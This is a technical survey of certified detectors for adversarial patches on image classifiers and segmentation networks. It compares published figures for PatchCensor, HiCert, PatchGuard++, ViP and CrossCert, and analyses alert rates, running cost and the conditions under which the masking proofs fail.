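Silent accuracy has a similar weakness, because a detector can raise it by staying silent on very few pictures. Huang and colleagues report that PatchCensor's silent accuracy on ImageNet rises from 89.7% to 94.8% as the patch bound grows from 0.5% to 25% of the picture, and take this as a sign that the detector remains usable against strong attackers. Over the same range, the share of pictures on which PatchCensor is silent falls from 80.3% to 39.1%.

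Their adapted version of McCoyd and colleagues' detector, which uses PatchCensor's mask positions and a ResNet-50, is a starker example. Without fine-tuning, on traffic signs with a 4.6% patch, it had a silent accuracy of 100% but was silent on only 11.94% of the signs.

### When so many alerts may be acceptable

Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that HiCert gets its certificates by raising alerts indiscriminately. They argue that safety comes before usefulness in critical systems, citing nuclear plants that stop for maintenance and earthquake warning systems with many false alarms. They would rather send a correctly labelled picture for a second look than let an attacker exploit it.

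At τ = 0.8, HiCert keeps 61.2% of the pictures that are certified and silent under the strict rule (42.4 out of 69.3). When HiCert is silent, the label is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the strict rule. The false silent ratio falls from 37.9% to 6.1%, so HiCert raises an alert on nearly all the pictures the classifier mislabels.

At τ = 0.8, HiCert alerts more often on mislabelled clean pictures (94%) than on correctly labelled ones (49%). The strict rule is more selective, alerting on 62% and 16%. Among clean pictures that set off an alert, 45% are mislabelled under the strict rule, 29% under HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 20% at τ = 0.9. If the detector alerted on every picture, the figure would be 17.5%.

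Whether the extra alerts are worthwhile depends mostly on whether the operator is worried about attacks. If nobody attacks, HiCert at τ = 0.8 raises about six extra alerts for each silent error it prevents. If an attacker may patch any picture, HiCert reduces the share of pictures without a guarantee from 30.7% to 6.2% and raises about 1.3 extra alerts per newly certified picture. The extra alerts are much more worthwhile in the second case, and the right choice of τ also depends on how rare attacks are.

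The improvement in silent accuracy is weaker evidence for HiCert than the certificates are, because a detector that withholds more than half of its predictions should do better on the rest. Huang and colleagues compare their own scheme to selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to answer when it is unsure. HiCert is silent on 43.5% of pictures and right on 97.5% of those. A plain classifier that answered only on its most confident 43.5% might do as well without any masks. Zhou and colleagues compare HiCert only with other certified detectors, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from masking.

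HiCert can still be useful, depending on the application. At a checkpoint where a guard would otherwise inspect everyone, an alert rate of 57% saves 43% of the inspections. But a driver who had to take over at more than half of all road signs would soon switch the system off.

### A checklist for reporting a result

A reader can judge a certified detector if its authors do the following:

1. State the patch bound in pixels together with the size of the picture, the number and width of the masks, and whether the guarantee covers every wrong label or only changed labels.
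2. Give the clean accuracy of the exact network that produced the certificates, with alerts ignored. Don't pair a pretrained network's clean accuracy with a fine-tuned network's certified accuracy.
3. Give the correct-and-silent rate under its own name, even for the strict rule, where it equals certified accuracy.
4. Say whether certified accuracy includes pictures that set off an alert when clean. If it does, also give the share that are correctly labelled, certified and silent.
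5. Give the false alert ratio and the total alert rate on clean pictures, including the mislabelled ones.
6. Report silent accuracy only next to the share of pictures on which the detector is silent.
7. Take all the figures from the same threshold. If the detector has a τ, show several values of it, and choose the one to recommend on pictures outside the test set.
8. Give the number of test pictures. With 500 pictures and a certified accuracy near 70%, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, while with all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures it is about 0.4.

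## Comparing published schemes on equal terms

Published certified accuracies on ImageNet against a 2% patch run from 28% for PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8 to 82% for HiCert. These figures do not rank the alert rules, because each group also chose its own classifier, masks and threshold, and not all of them measure clean accuracy the same way. Even a single scheme has several certified accuracies:

| Scheme | Designers' own figure | Re-run with the official code | Same rule on a shared masked autoencoder |
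|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 39.0% | none | 61.4% |
| PatchCensor | 67.1% pretrained, 69.4% fine-tuned | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| ViP | 74.6% | 74.0% | 69.3% |

The re-runs come from the CrossCert experiments of Zhou and colleagues, and the last column comes from the same group's HiCert experiments. The ViP re-run was within one percentage point of the original, but not all re-runs were that close. Huang and colleagues reported 83.3% on CIFAR-10 against a 2.4% patch for their adapted version of McCoyd and colleagues' detector, while the re-run reached 72.3%. The re-run used ordinary fine-tuning, without masked pictures, which may explain the drop.

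The ranking of two schemes can also depend on the patch size. In the CrossCert experiments on ImageNet, CrossCert certified 67.8% against a 1% patch and PatchCensor certified 66.2%. Against a 2% patch, CrossCert fell to 63.2% and PatchCensor stayed at 66.2%. A 1% patch is 22 pixels wide and can touch three tokens along each axis, so PatchCensor needs the same masks for both sizes. Pixel masks can shrink with the patch, so a test at 1% favours schemes that use them.

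### One network and one set of masks

To compare only the rules, Zhou and colleagues resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, used one masked autoencoder per dataset and the same 36 pixel masks throughout, and applied three rules to the resulting predictions. The strict rule's result also applies to PatchCensor and ViP, because all three certify the same correctly labelled pictures when they use the same network and masks. The patch is 32 pixels wide on ImageNet and GTSRB and 35 on CIFAR-100.

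| Rule | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the network | 82.5% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Strict rule | 69.3% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 88.4% | 91.7% |

At τ = 0.5, HiCert certifies 6 to 9 percentage points more than the strict rule, and PatchGuard++ certifies 5 to 8 percentage points less. The order is the same on all three datasets, as it must be, because every picture that PatchGuard++ certifies also passes the strict rule's check, and every picture that passes that check also passes HiCert's.

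Those differences are small compared with the effect of the network. PatchGuard++ rose from 39.0% to 61.4% when the masked autoencoder and pixel masks replaced BagNet and its feature masks. ViP leads PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.5 by 36 points in the original papers, but the strict rule leads by 8 points when the network and masks are shared.

HiCert also scores higher on certified accuracy, because that metric includes pictures that set off an alert when clean. The strict rule has a larger share of pictures that are certified and raise no alert when clean.

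### Why ViP's own figure is higher

ViP's published result is 74.6%, which is 5.3 points higher than the 69.3% used to represent it in the shared comparison. Zhou and colleagues describe the two results as comparable, but the gap is more than half of HiCert's 8.6-point lead over the strict rule at τ = 0.5. If the gap comes from the masks, the shared comparison understates how well the strict rule can perform.

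ViP's network has slightly higher clean accuracy, 83.7% against 82.5%, but this explains little of the gap. In the CrossCert re-run, a masked autoencoder with a clean accuracy of 82.8% still certified 74.0% with ViP's token masks.

Narrower masks are a more promising explanation. For a 32-pixel patch, ViP's masks are 48 pixels wide and the pixel masks 64. If width were the main cause, however, ViP's lead should disappear when the two kinds of mask are about equally wide, and the formulas for mask width give two such cases:

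| Test | Token mask width | Pixel mask width | ViP | Strict rule with pixel masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32-pixel patch | 48 | 64 | 74.6% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet, 112-pixel patch | 128 | 130 | 53.4% | about 47% |
| CIFAR-100, 35-pixel patch | 64 | 66 | 78.3% (re-run) | 75.0% |

ViP still leads by 6 points on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-100 when the masks are nearly equal in width, even though its network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is half a point lower.

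The remaining difference is between removing tokens and blanking out pixels. A masked autoencoder learns from pictures with missing tokens, so it may cope better with an absent token than with a blank square. Plain transformers lack this pretraining, and token masks gave them no consistent advantage, which fits this idea. On ImageNet, the PatchCensor re-run with token masks reached 66.2%, and the strict rule with pixel masks reached 64.9% on a similar transformer. On CIFAR-100, token masks gave 72.7% against a 35-pixel patch and pixel masks gave about 78% against a 32-pixel patch, with 64-pixel-wide masks in both tests.

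No published experiment tests any of these explanations directly. A direct test would run the same trained weights with both kinds of mask, but these figures come from networks fine-tuned separately. HiCert's proof also works with token masks, so HiCert would probably gain from them, but Zhou and colleagues did not try them.

### How much the classifier matters

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with a plain vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Both rules with a threshold use τ = 0.8 here.

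| Rule | Masked autoencoder | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.5% | 81.7% | 80.4% |
| PatchGuard++ | 42.4% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Strict rule | 69.3% | 64.9% | 55.9% |
| HiCert | 82.0% | 73.6% | 70.1% |

The table corrects an apparent slip in Zhou and colleagues' text, which swaps the figures for the last two networks, for both PatchGuard++ and HiCert. As printed, PatchGuard++ certifies 57.8% with the ResNet and the strict rule only 55.9%, which is impossible because PatchGuard++ never certifies a picture that the strict rule rejects. HiCert's figures have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues list its certified ratio, which includes mislabelled pictures, as 72.7% and 74.7% for the two networks. They also give two values, 16.8 and 9.8, which match HiCert's gains over the strict rule only if the 72.7% belongs to the ResNet.

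Clean accuracy varies by 2 percentage points across the three networks, while the strict rule's certified accuracy varies by 13. A different rule can make up for a weaker network's lower certified accuracy. HiCert with the ResNet certifies slightly more pictures than the strict rule with the masked autoencoder, but it labels only 45.5% of clean pictures correctly without an alert, compared with 69.3% for the latter.

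PatchGuard++ does best with the plain transformer, another exception to Zhou and colleagues' claim for the masked autoencoder. This is probably because the masked autoencoder is less confident in its correct masked predictions, so more of them fall below 0.8. The same τ can therefore affect networks differently, and comparing them at one τ can mislead. With a suitable threshold, the masked autoencoder does better on both measures. HiCert certifies 77.9% and labels 61.4% correctly without an alert on the masked autoencoder at τ = 0.5, compared with 73.6% and 57.8% on the plain transformer at τ = 0.8.

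Training can matter more than the architecture or the rule. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used PatchCleanser's 36 masks and procedure on GTSRB and changed only how the classifier was trained. They trained it on signs covered by random pairs of those masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. For a ResNet-50 and a 2.4% patch, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

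Saxena and colleagues' measurements on a smaller network show the cause. With ordinary training, a single mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of signs, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59% because it hid the digits or the symbol. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. These results are for recovery, which requires 666 correct predictions per sign instead of 36, so a detector would start with higher certified accuracy. The baseline is also weaker than the usual PatchCleanser, whose designers already fine-tune with random cutout. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once and tested on 2,000 signs.

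### Patches from 16 to 112 pixels

With the number of masks fixed at 36, a wider patch needs wider masks, and certified accuracy falls. These are the results for the masked autoencoder on ImageNet, again with τ = 0.8:

| Patch width | Mask width | Share of picture hidden | PatchGuard++ | Strict rule | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 5.0% | 45.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 32 | 64 | 8.2% | 42.4% | 69.3% | 82.0% |
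| 112 | 130 | 33.7% | about 22% | about 47% | at least 74% |

Zhou and colleagues give the 112-pixel results as fractions of the 16-pixel results, so each figure in the last row is the 16-pixel result multiplied by that fraction. At 112 pixels, the strict rule keeps 65.6% of its 16-pixel result, PatchGuard++ keeps 48.3%, and HiCert keeps more than 90%.

HiCert is reported to be less sensitive to patch size, which is true of its certificates but not of its usefulness on clean pictures. Its correct-and-silent rate equals PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy at the same τ, so it falls from 45% to about 22% as the patch grows. With a 112-pixel patch, HiCert raises an alert on nearly three quarters of the clean pictures that the network labels correctly. The wider masks produce many more low-confidence predictions, which trigger alerts.

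The drop is steeper for the plain transformer on CIFAR-100. At 32 pixels, all three rules keep about 95% of their 16-pixel certified accuracy. By 112 pixels, HiCert has fallen from 87.4% to about 55%, the strict rule from 81.7% to 41%, and PatchGuard++ from 76% to 34%. HiCert can tolerate a wrong masked prediction only if the network has low confidence in it, and this transformer is probably more often confident in its mistakes when a third of the image is masked.

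Architecture has the largest effect on traffic signs. Against a 16-pixel patch on GTSRB, the strict rule certifies about half as many signs with the ResNet as with the masked autoencoder. HiCert certifies 93.0% with the masked autoencoder, 80.7% with the plain transformer and 80.6% with the ResNet. Its ResNet figure is nearly double the strict rule's, but with that model HiCert labels only 29.8% of clean signs correctly without an alert.

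### Attacking the pictures without a certificate

A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, so Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors. They believe they were the first to run a real patch attack on certified detectors. They tested three patch widths (32, 64 and 96 pixels) on the masked autoencoder, in these steps:

1. Take the first 500 pictures from each shuffled dataset, including any that the network mislabels.
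2. For each picture and patch width, start from 80 random patches and improve each one over 150 steps, using the network's gradients to push it towards a wrong label. The program comes from Levine and Feizi's earlier work.
3. After every step, run each detector at each threshold on the patched picture.
4. Count the detector as defeated on that picture if a single patched version gets a wrong label without an alert.

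This gives up to 12,000 patched versions of each picture for each patch width. On ImageNet, the attack defeated the strict rule on more than a quarter of the pictures at every width, and HiCert on fewer than a fifth. It defeated the strict rule on 18.6% to 27.7% of the pictures in CIFAR-100 and 6.8% to 18.8% in GTSRB, depending on the width.

For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues highlight that the attack failed on 94% of pictures under HiCert at τ = 0.8, on 67.2% under the strict rule, and on 6.4% to 49.4% under PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8. They do not state the patch width. The PatchGuard++ range cannot all come from τ = 0.8, because at that threshold the detector certifies about 22% of pictures even against a 112-pixel patch, and no attack can defeat it on a certified picture. If the range covers thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, the patch cannot be 32 pixels wide, because PatchGuard++ certifies 61.4%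 of pictures at that width with τ = 0.5. All three figures therefore probably refer to a 64- or 96-pixel patch and should not be compared with the 69.3% for 32 pixels.

### How far the certificate understates robustness

With a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, the strict rule certifies 69.3% of pictures, and the attack defeats it on more than 25%. Measured robustness is therefore below 75%, which is less than 6 points above the certified figure, give or take 4 points of sampling error on 500 pictures. If the 67.2% figure is for a wider patch, the strict rule's certified accuracy at that width is between 47% and 69%, so the gap is at most about 20 points.

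The gap between measured and certified robustness is wider on traffic signs. The strict rule certifies 74.3% of GTSRB signs against a 32-pixel patch. If the low end of the range belongs to this patch, the smallest, the attack defeated the rule on 6.8% of signs. That fits the statement that the attack broke just over a quarter of the uncertified signs. Measured robustness would then be 93.2%, 19 percentage points above the certified figure.

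Part of this gap may come from the attack rather than the signs. The program had full access to the network but not to the masks or thresholds, and it tried only to produce a wrong label, not to make the masked copies agree on it. An attacker who knew the masks would put the patch where every covering mask already produces the same wrong label, then optimise it so that the full picture and the other copies produce that label too. If a sign has only one wrong masked prediction, at most 1,089 of the 37,249 patch positions are open to a silent attack. Only two or three of the 80 starts would land there if their positions were random. Chiang and colleagues showed with two earlier defences how much an attack can improve once it takes the defence into account, so 93.2% is only an upper limit on the strict rule's robustness, and 74.3% is the lower limit.

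Saxena and colleagues' results show how far accuracy under attack can exceed certified accuracy when the attack is weak. They optimised a patch for 100 steps at one random position, against the classifier without its defence. Their ordinarily trained ResNet-50 still labelled 76.6% of the attacked signs correctly with no defence. With PatchCleanser it scored 74.6%, although its certified accuracy was only 4.8%. The retrained network scored 85.7%, with a certified accuracy of 60.0%. The 70-point gap for the first network is mostly due to the weak attack.

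The group that designed HiCert ran both the HiCert comparison and its attack, re-implemented the competing rules, and chose the shared masks. The code is public, but no outside group appears to have repeated either experiment as of October 2026. The newest related work covers recovery rather than detection, including MRCert, in which Zhou and colleagues also tested their certificates on pictures from actual attacks.

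## Running the detector: cost, alerts and wrong assumptions

Testers measure certified accuracy on labelled pictures, with no time limit. In use, a detector has to keep up with a camera, somebody has to respond to its alerts, and attackers can ignore the patch bound.

### Time per picture

A strict-rule detector with 36 masks runs its classifier 37 times per picture, once on the full picture and once per mask. HiCert and PatchGuard++ also need 37 runs with these masks. Zhou and colleagues timed HiCert on ImageNet with a 2% patch, running the classifier on V100 GPUs. The second column is calculated from PatchCleanser's formulas.

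| Masks | Share of the picture one mask hides | Time per picture | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.2% | 155 ms | 6 |
| 25 | 9.8% | 106 ms | 9 |
| 16 | 12.8% | 66 ms | 15 |
| 9 | 18.4% | 39 ms | 26 |
| 4 | 32.7% | 20 ms | 50 |
| none | 0% | 4 ms | 250 |

Each mask adds about 4 milliseconds, the time needed to classify the picture once. Running the masked copies on several GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

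Zhou and colleagues compare HiCert's 0.16 seconds with 0.92 seconds for the original PatchCensor and ViP. They take the 0.92-second figure from Li and colleagues' ViP paper and do not mention the hardware. That figure is for the smallest patches, which need 169 token masks, so it comes to 5.4 milliseconds per mask. Most of the sixfold gap therefore comes from the number of masks, and none from HiCert's alert rule.

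Using fewer masks is the easiest way to save time. HiCert's certified ratio hardly changed between 36 masks and 4. Its false alert ratio stayed about the same down to 16 masks and rose by about 5% at 4, so using 16 masks instead of 36 cuts the time by more than half with little change in either ratio. This probably depends on the masked autoencoder, which handles large masks well, and on HiCert's tolerance for low-confidence errors. Under the strict rule, each additional wrong masked prediction can prevent an image from being certified.

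PatchCensor runs faster with a larger patch bound, because wider token masks have fewer positions. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the bound with speed in mind. Raising it from 2% to 25% of the image cuts the time to about a third but nearly halves the pretrained network's certified accuracy on ImageNet, so speed alone is a poor reason to raise the bound.

A strict-rule detector can also stop at the first disagreement, since one is enough for an alert. This saves time only on pictures that trigger alerts. The detector still has to run every mask on the other pictures, so the maximum running time doesn't change.

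At 30 frames a second, a detector has 33 milliseconds to check each frame, and only the four-mask version of HiCert is that fast on a V100. A car may not need to check every frame, because a sign stays in view for many of them. Zhou and colleagues leave real-time video and the use of information from neighbouring frames to future work.

### Responding to an alert

An alert gives the operator neither a reliable label nor the location of the patch. The mask that produced the odd label may be covering the patch, but an attacker can also cause disagreement among copies where the patch is still visible, and on a clean picture a copy may disagree because its mask hides the object. The operator cannot tell from the labels which of these happened.

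These detectors therefore rely on a fallback outside the classifier. Huang and colleagues want a driving assistant to hand control to the driver and to show how reliable its suggestions are. The CrossCert paper suggests discarding the picture or passing it to another procedure along with the alert. Discarding makes sense when another picture will arrive soon. Handing over control requires a driver who is paying attention and has time to react.

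Zhou and colleagues also noticed that HiCert raises alerts on some pictures and not on others that look very similar. They suggest taking a few shots in quick succession before deciding, but they don't specify how to combine the results, and the choice matters a great deal. Take the strict rule's ImageNet figures, 24.1% alerts on clean pictures and 30.7% of pictures uncertified, and suppose that three shots behave independently:

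- If the operator accepts the label from any silent shot, all three shots of a clean object trigger alerts only 1.4% of the time. But an attacker needs only one uncertified shot, and there is at least one 67% of the time.
- If the operator accepts a label only when two shots return it silently, about 15% of clean objects still need a fallback. The attacker now needs two uncertified shots, which happens 22% of the time.

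Requiring two shots without an alert is better on both counts than relying on a single shot, while accepting the sign if any one shot raises no alert makes an attack much easier. Real shots of the same sign resemble each other, so the actual gains would be smaller.

### One real alert in 2,400

Suppose attackers patch 1 picture in 10,000, and the detector raises an alert on 24% of clean pictures, as the strict rule does on ImageNet. Out of 10,000 pictures, 9,999 are clean and trigger about 2,400 alerts. The patched picture triggers at most one. In general, if attackers patch a share p of the pictures, the detector alerts on a share a of the clean ones, and every patched picture triggers an alert, then

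share of alerts that are real = p / (p + a(1 − p))

If 1 in 10,000 pictures is attacked (p = 0.0001) and the detector alerts on 24% of clean pictures (a = 0.24), about 1 in 2,400 alerts is a real attack. If checking an alert takes ten seconds, the operator spends nearly seven hours for each attack found. HiCert at τ = 0.8 alerts on 57% of clean pictures, so only 1 in 5,700 of its alerts is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to alert on only 0.01% of clean pictures. No detector in the ImageNet comparisons comes close to that while keeping a useful certified accuracy.

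False alerts on mislabelled pictures are still useful. They make up 45% of the strict rule's alerts on clean pictures, so an operator who checks the label after each alert will find a wrong label almost half the time. Calling security after each alert would almost always be a mistake.

Ordinary mistakes also account for most of the errors that raise no alert. Under the strict rule, the classifier mislabels about 660 of the 10,000 pictures without an alert, while the attack causes at most one such error. At this attack rate, a more accurate classifier would prevent far more errors than a better detector. The comparison changes if the attacker picks the picture where an error does the most damage.

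### Alerts on demand

Xiang and colleagues object that a patch can force McCoyd and colleagues' detector to raise alerts. The same objection applies to all the detectors described so far. On a certified picture, any patch that changes the label must set off an alert, so the guarantee itself helps an attacker who wants one. A sticker designed for an undefended classifier is enough, and the attacker doesn't need to know there is a detector. HiCert is even easier to trigger, since a patch only has to push the confidence of one masked prediction below τ.

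A few such stickers could close an automated gate, repeatedly stop a driverless car, or wear out the people who check alerts. A 24% false alert rate might wear those people out even without any stickers.

### CrossCert: some pictures that cannot trigger an alert

CrossCert is the main attempt to fix this. If a picture has its unwavering certificate, no patch within the bound can change the label or set off an alert. CrossCert does this by running two certified recovery defences and comparing their labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-service passport counter that can still match a traveller whose face is partly injured or covered.

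The first defence is a version of PatchCleanser. The original works as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every possible second mask to it. If all the two-mask labels for that copy agree, output their label.
3. If no copy passes step 2, output the majority label.

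If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, this procedure returns the correct label for every patched version. When the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the picture is clean, so the label is correct under every second mask. When the first mask leaves some of the patch visible, one of the second masks hides it and gives the correct label, so the two-mask labels cannot all agree on a wrong one.

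CrossCert raises an alert whenever the procedure reaches step 3, which required a small change to step 2. An attacker could leave the correct label in the majority and make a few copies disagree. The original procedure would skip the copy that hides the patch, reject the copies that disagree and reach step 3, where it would return the correct label but now also raise an alert. CrossCert therefore applies step 2 to every copy. The copy that hides the patch always passes, so a patched version of a recoverable picture never reaches step 3.

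The second defence classifies small pieces of the picture separately and picks the most common label, as in Levine and Feizi's scheme. It certifies that label if its count exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the number of pieces a patch can touch.

CrossCert outputs the first defence's label and raises an alert if the second defence's label differs or the first defence reaches step 3. An image gets the unwavering certificate if both defences can certify recovery and they give the clean image the same label. Both defences then return that label for every patched version, and neither alert condition can occur.

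A weaker certificate guarantees only that any changed label triggers an alert. If just one defence can recover the label, and the two agree on the clean image, an attack that fools the other defence makes them disagree. CrossCert can also certify some images that neither defence can recover. For each defence, it lists every pair of patch position and wrong label that an attacker might achieve without an alert:

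- For the masking defence, a pair goes on the list if two masks together cover the patch position and the clean picture gets that wrong label under both masks. The two masks may be the same one.
- For the voting defence, a pair goes on the list if the pieces that the patch touches, plus the untouched votes for the wrong label, are at least as many as the untouched votes for the current label.

If no pair is on both lists, the attacker cannot make the two defences agree on a wrong label. Suppose the masking defence could misread a 30 sign as 80 only if the patch is in the top left, and the voting defence only if it is in the bottom right. A single patch cannot be in both places, so the sign gets a certificate. On ImageNet, comparing the lists adds about 2 points to certified accuracy for detection. In one test on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet and a small patch, it added 10 points.

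The table gives the ImageNet results for a vision transformer with a clean accuracy of about 82%. Each column includes the pictures in the column to its left.

| Patch size | Label cannot change and no alert is possible | Label cannot change | Any change of label triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.7% | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| 2% | 39.5% | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| 3% | 35.5% | 54.6% | 59.5% |

The same group's HiCert report lists CrossCert's certified accuracy for detection as 64.8% against a 2% patch, compared with the 63.2% above. Both figures are below PatchCensor's for that patch size.

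For a 2% patch, the unwavering certificate covers slightly less than half of the correctly labelled pictures. On another 18% of all pictures, the label is safe but an attacker may be able to force an alert. The voting defence limits the unwavering certificate's coverage, because the masking defence alone can certify recovery for 57.8%. With a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a 2.4% patch, the masking defence certifies 53.6%, but the unwavering share is only 8.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this low share to the training settings they used.

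An attacker who can choose which sign to deface will pick one without the certificate, so CrossCert helps most against attackers who cannot choose their target. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often CrossCert raises an alert on clean pictures, so we can't do the base-rate calculation for it.

The extra computation is large. Certifying ImageNet took about 41 hours on a machine with four 2080 Ti cards. The masking defence took 83.3% of that time and the voting defence 16.5%. If this covers the 50,000 validation pictures once, that is about 3 seconds per picture, roughly 20 times HiCert's 0.155 seconds, although the hardware is different. Certification has to check all 666 combinations of one or two masks. A live input usually takes less time, since the masking defence stops after 36 runs if the labels agree. But a patch that causes disagreement forces a second round of masking, so an attacker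 who cannot trigger an alert may still be able to slow the system.

### When the patch breaks the rules

The proof of the agreement rule assumes that the attacker adds only one patch, no larger than the bound, and changes nothing else in the picture. The six-pixel strip (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) shows what happens when any of these assumptions is wrong. Its masks hide pixels 0–2, 2–4 and 3–5, and its certificate covers one patch up to 2 pixels wide. The attacker writes −9 into every patch pixel.

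| Attack | Full strip | Pixels 0–2 masked | Pixels 2–4 masked | Pixels 3–5 masked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch on pixels 2–3, as assumed | −10, blue | −5, blue | 6, red | −5, blue | alert |
| One patch on pixels 1–3, too wide | −21, blue | −5, blue | −5, blue | −16, blue | silent and wrong |
| Two one-pixel patches, on pixels 0 and 5 | −10, blue | −5, blue | −16, blue | −5, blue | silent and wrong |
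| One patch on pixels 2–3 that also tints the other pixels from 2 to −1 | −22, blue | −11, blue | −3, blue | −11, blue | silent and wrong |

If the patch is too large, the proof can fail at step 1, which picks a mask that covers the whole patch. No mask covers a 3-pixel patch on pixels 1–3, so every masked copy contains at least one of the attacker's pixels. The same patch on pixels 0–2 would still fit under a mask and trigger an alert.

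This also happens with the 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet. If the patch is 33 pixels wide, no mask covers it at 4% of its possible positions. This rises to 67% at 48 pixels and 99.9% at 64 pixels. A leaf one pixel too wide will probably land where a mask still covers it, but an attacker will choose a position that no mask covers. When a car halves its distance to a sign, a sticker that was 32 pixels wide in the frame becomes 64 pixels wide, and the car loses nearly all of this protection.

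With two patches, the proof again fails at step 1, because each patch lies under some mask but there may be no single mask that covers both. The two patches in the table have the same total area as the one patch the certificate allows, so a limit on area alone doesn't protect the strip. The guarantee still holds if both patches fit under one mask. Otherwise, the defender needs copies with two masks each.

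**Changes outside the patch.** The proof fails at step 2 if pixels outside the patch also change, because that step assumes the attacked picture matches the clean one everywhere else. A real object can change those pixels by casting a shadow, reflecting light onto its surroundings or making the camera adjust its exposure. The copy that hides the patch then differs from the clean masked copy, and the classifier may give it a different label, as it does in the last row of the table.

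Some of these changes affect only pixels near the patch. Resizing, for example, blends neighbouring pixels and may make the patch a pixel or two wider than expected, which a slightly larger bound on patch size covers. A change in exposure affects the whole picture, so no mask can hide it. The proof then applies to the patch-free picture with the new exposure, and the guarantee still holds if that picture would have been certified. Test pictures should therefore include the lighting and camera settings under which the detector will be used.

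Huang and colleagues set a similar condition for PatchCensor's statistical guarantee, which holds only if the image outside the patch comes from a similar distribution before and after deployment. A change of camera, country or season can make the estimate wrong, but it doesn't affect the proof.

Huang and colleagues also consider a detector more practical than a recovery scheme, partly because it needs no retraining. The operator can therefore set a larger bound for a camera that gets close to its subjects. They think large bounds also help with natural problems, such as an unfamiliar object in front of the camera. But the bound is still a guess about the attacker, and an operator who guesses too low gets no warning, since the detector raises no alert in any of the three failures in the table.

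## Extending the method to segmentation and object detection

The strict agreement rule compares one label with another, so it needs a classifier that gives each picture a single label. Many vision systems produce something else, such as a label for every pixel, a list of boxes around objects, or movements for a robot arm. When a mask hides the patch, the model's output on that masked copy is still the same with or without the attack, but the designer has to decide when two such outputs agree and what an alert should cover.

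### A certificate for each pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label such as "road", "building" or "sky". In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues put a patch on the rear window of a car in a street picture. The patch covered 1% of the picture and changed the labels across much of the scene.

Their defence, Demasked Smoothing, applies the strict rule to each pixel separately. The difficulty is that the network has to label the pixels under the mask too. It treats a black bar as one more object in the scene, and every pixel lies under at least one mask, so nearly every pixel would get a wrong label in some copy. Yatsura and colleagues therefore fill the hole before segmenting:

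1. Segment the full picture.
2. For each mask, blank out the region and let an inpainting model, a network trained to fill holes in pictures, reconstruct it from what is still visible.
3. Segment each reconstructed copy.
4. For each pixel, compare its label in the full picture with its labels in all the copies, and raise an alert on that pixel unless they all match.

The proof needs one extra step. If the mask M covers the patch, the masked copies x_M and x′_M of the clean and patched pictures are identical, so a deterministic inpainting model g fills both holes the same way, and g(x_M) = g(x′_M). The segmentation network then labels every pixel identically in both. If a pixel of the clean picture gets the same label under every mask, no patch can change that label without raising an alert on the pixel, even if the patch covers it. For example, if a sticker lies on a certified stretch of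 road, the system either labels the sticker's pixels "road" or raises an alert on them.

The masks are either vertical bars as high as the picture or horizontal bars as wide as the picture, spaced by the usual covering condition. The table gives results for a 1% patch on two sets of everyday scenes, ADE20K (150 classes) and COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes). The false alert ratio here is computed over pixels instead of pictures.

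| Dataset | Segmentation network | Masks | Pixels certified and correct | False alert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | BEiT-B | vertical | 63.6% | 20.0% |
| ADE20K | BEiT-B | horizontal | 58.3% | 25.2% |
| ADE20K | PSPNet | vertical | 60.6% | 20.1% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | PSPNet | vertical | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | DeepLab v3 | vertical | 46.6% | 21.9% |

With vertical masks, the false alert ratio is close to 20% throughout, so the certified figures on COCO-Stuff-10K are lower mostly because the networks label fewer pixels correctly to begin with. Yatsura and colleagues think vertical masks work better because most pictures have a horizon, and the columns that stay visible cross most of the background.

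Replacing black bars with inpainting raised the certified share from 21.2% to 62.9% in a test on 200 ADE20K images. None of the segmentation networks needed retraining.

Counting all pixels equally makes the method look better, because large areas such as walls and sky contain most of the pixels. Averaged over classes, BEiT-B correctly labels 64.5% of each class's pixels in ADE20K, but only 32.6% are certified. For classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the picture, the figures are 70.9% and 57.3%. The certificate is weakest for small objects, such as a distant pedestrian, because a patch can cover them completely.

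On a typical clean picture, about a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels raise alerts, so a system that stopped at any alert would almost always stop. Whatever uses the output has to handle alerts pixel by pixel, perhaps by treating the flagged pixels as unknown. Certification also takes a lot of computation, about two hours on five V100 GPUs for the 2,000 ADE20K validation pictures, or 18 GPU-seconds per picture.

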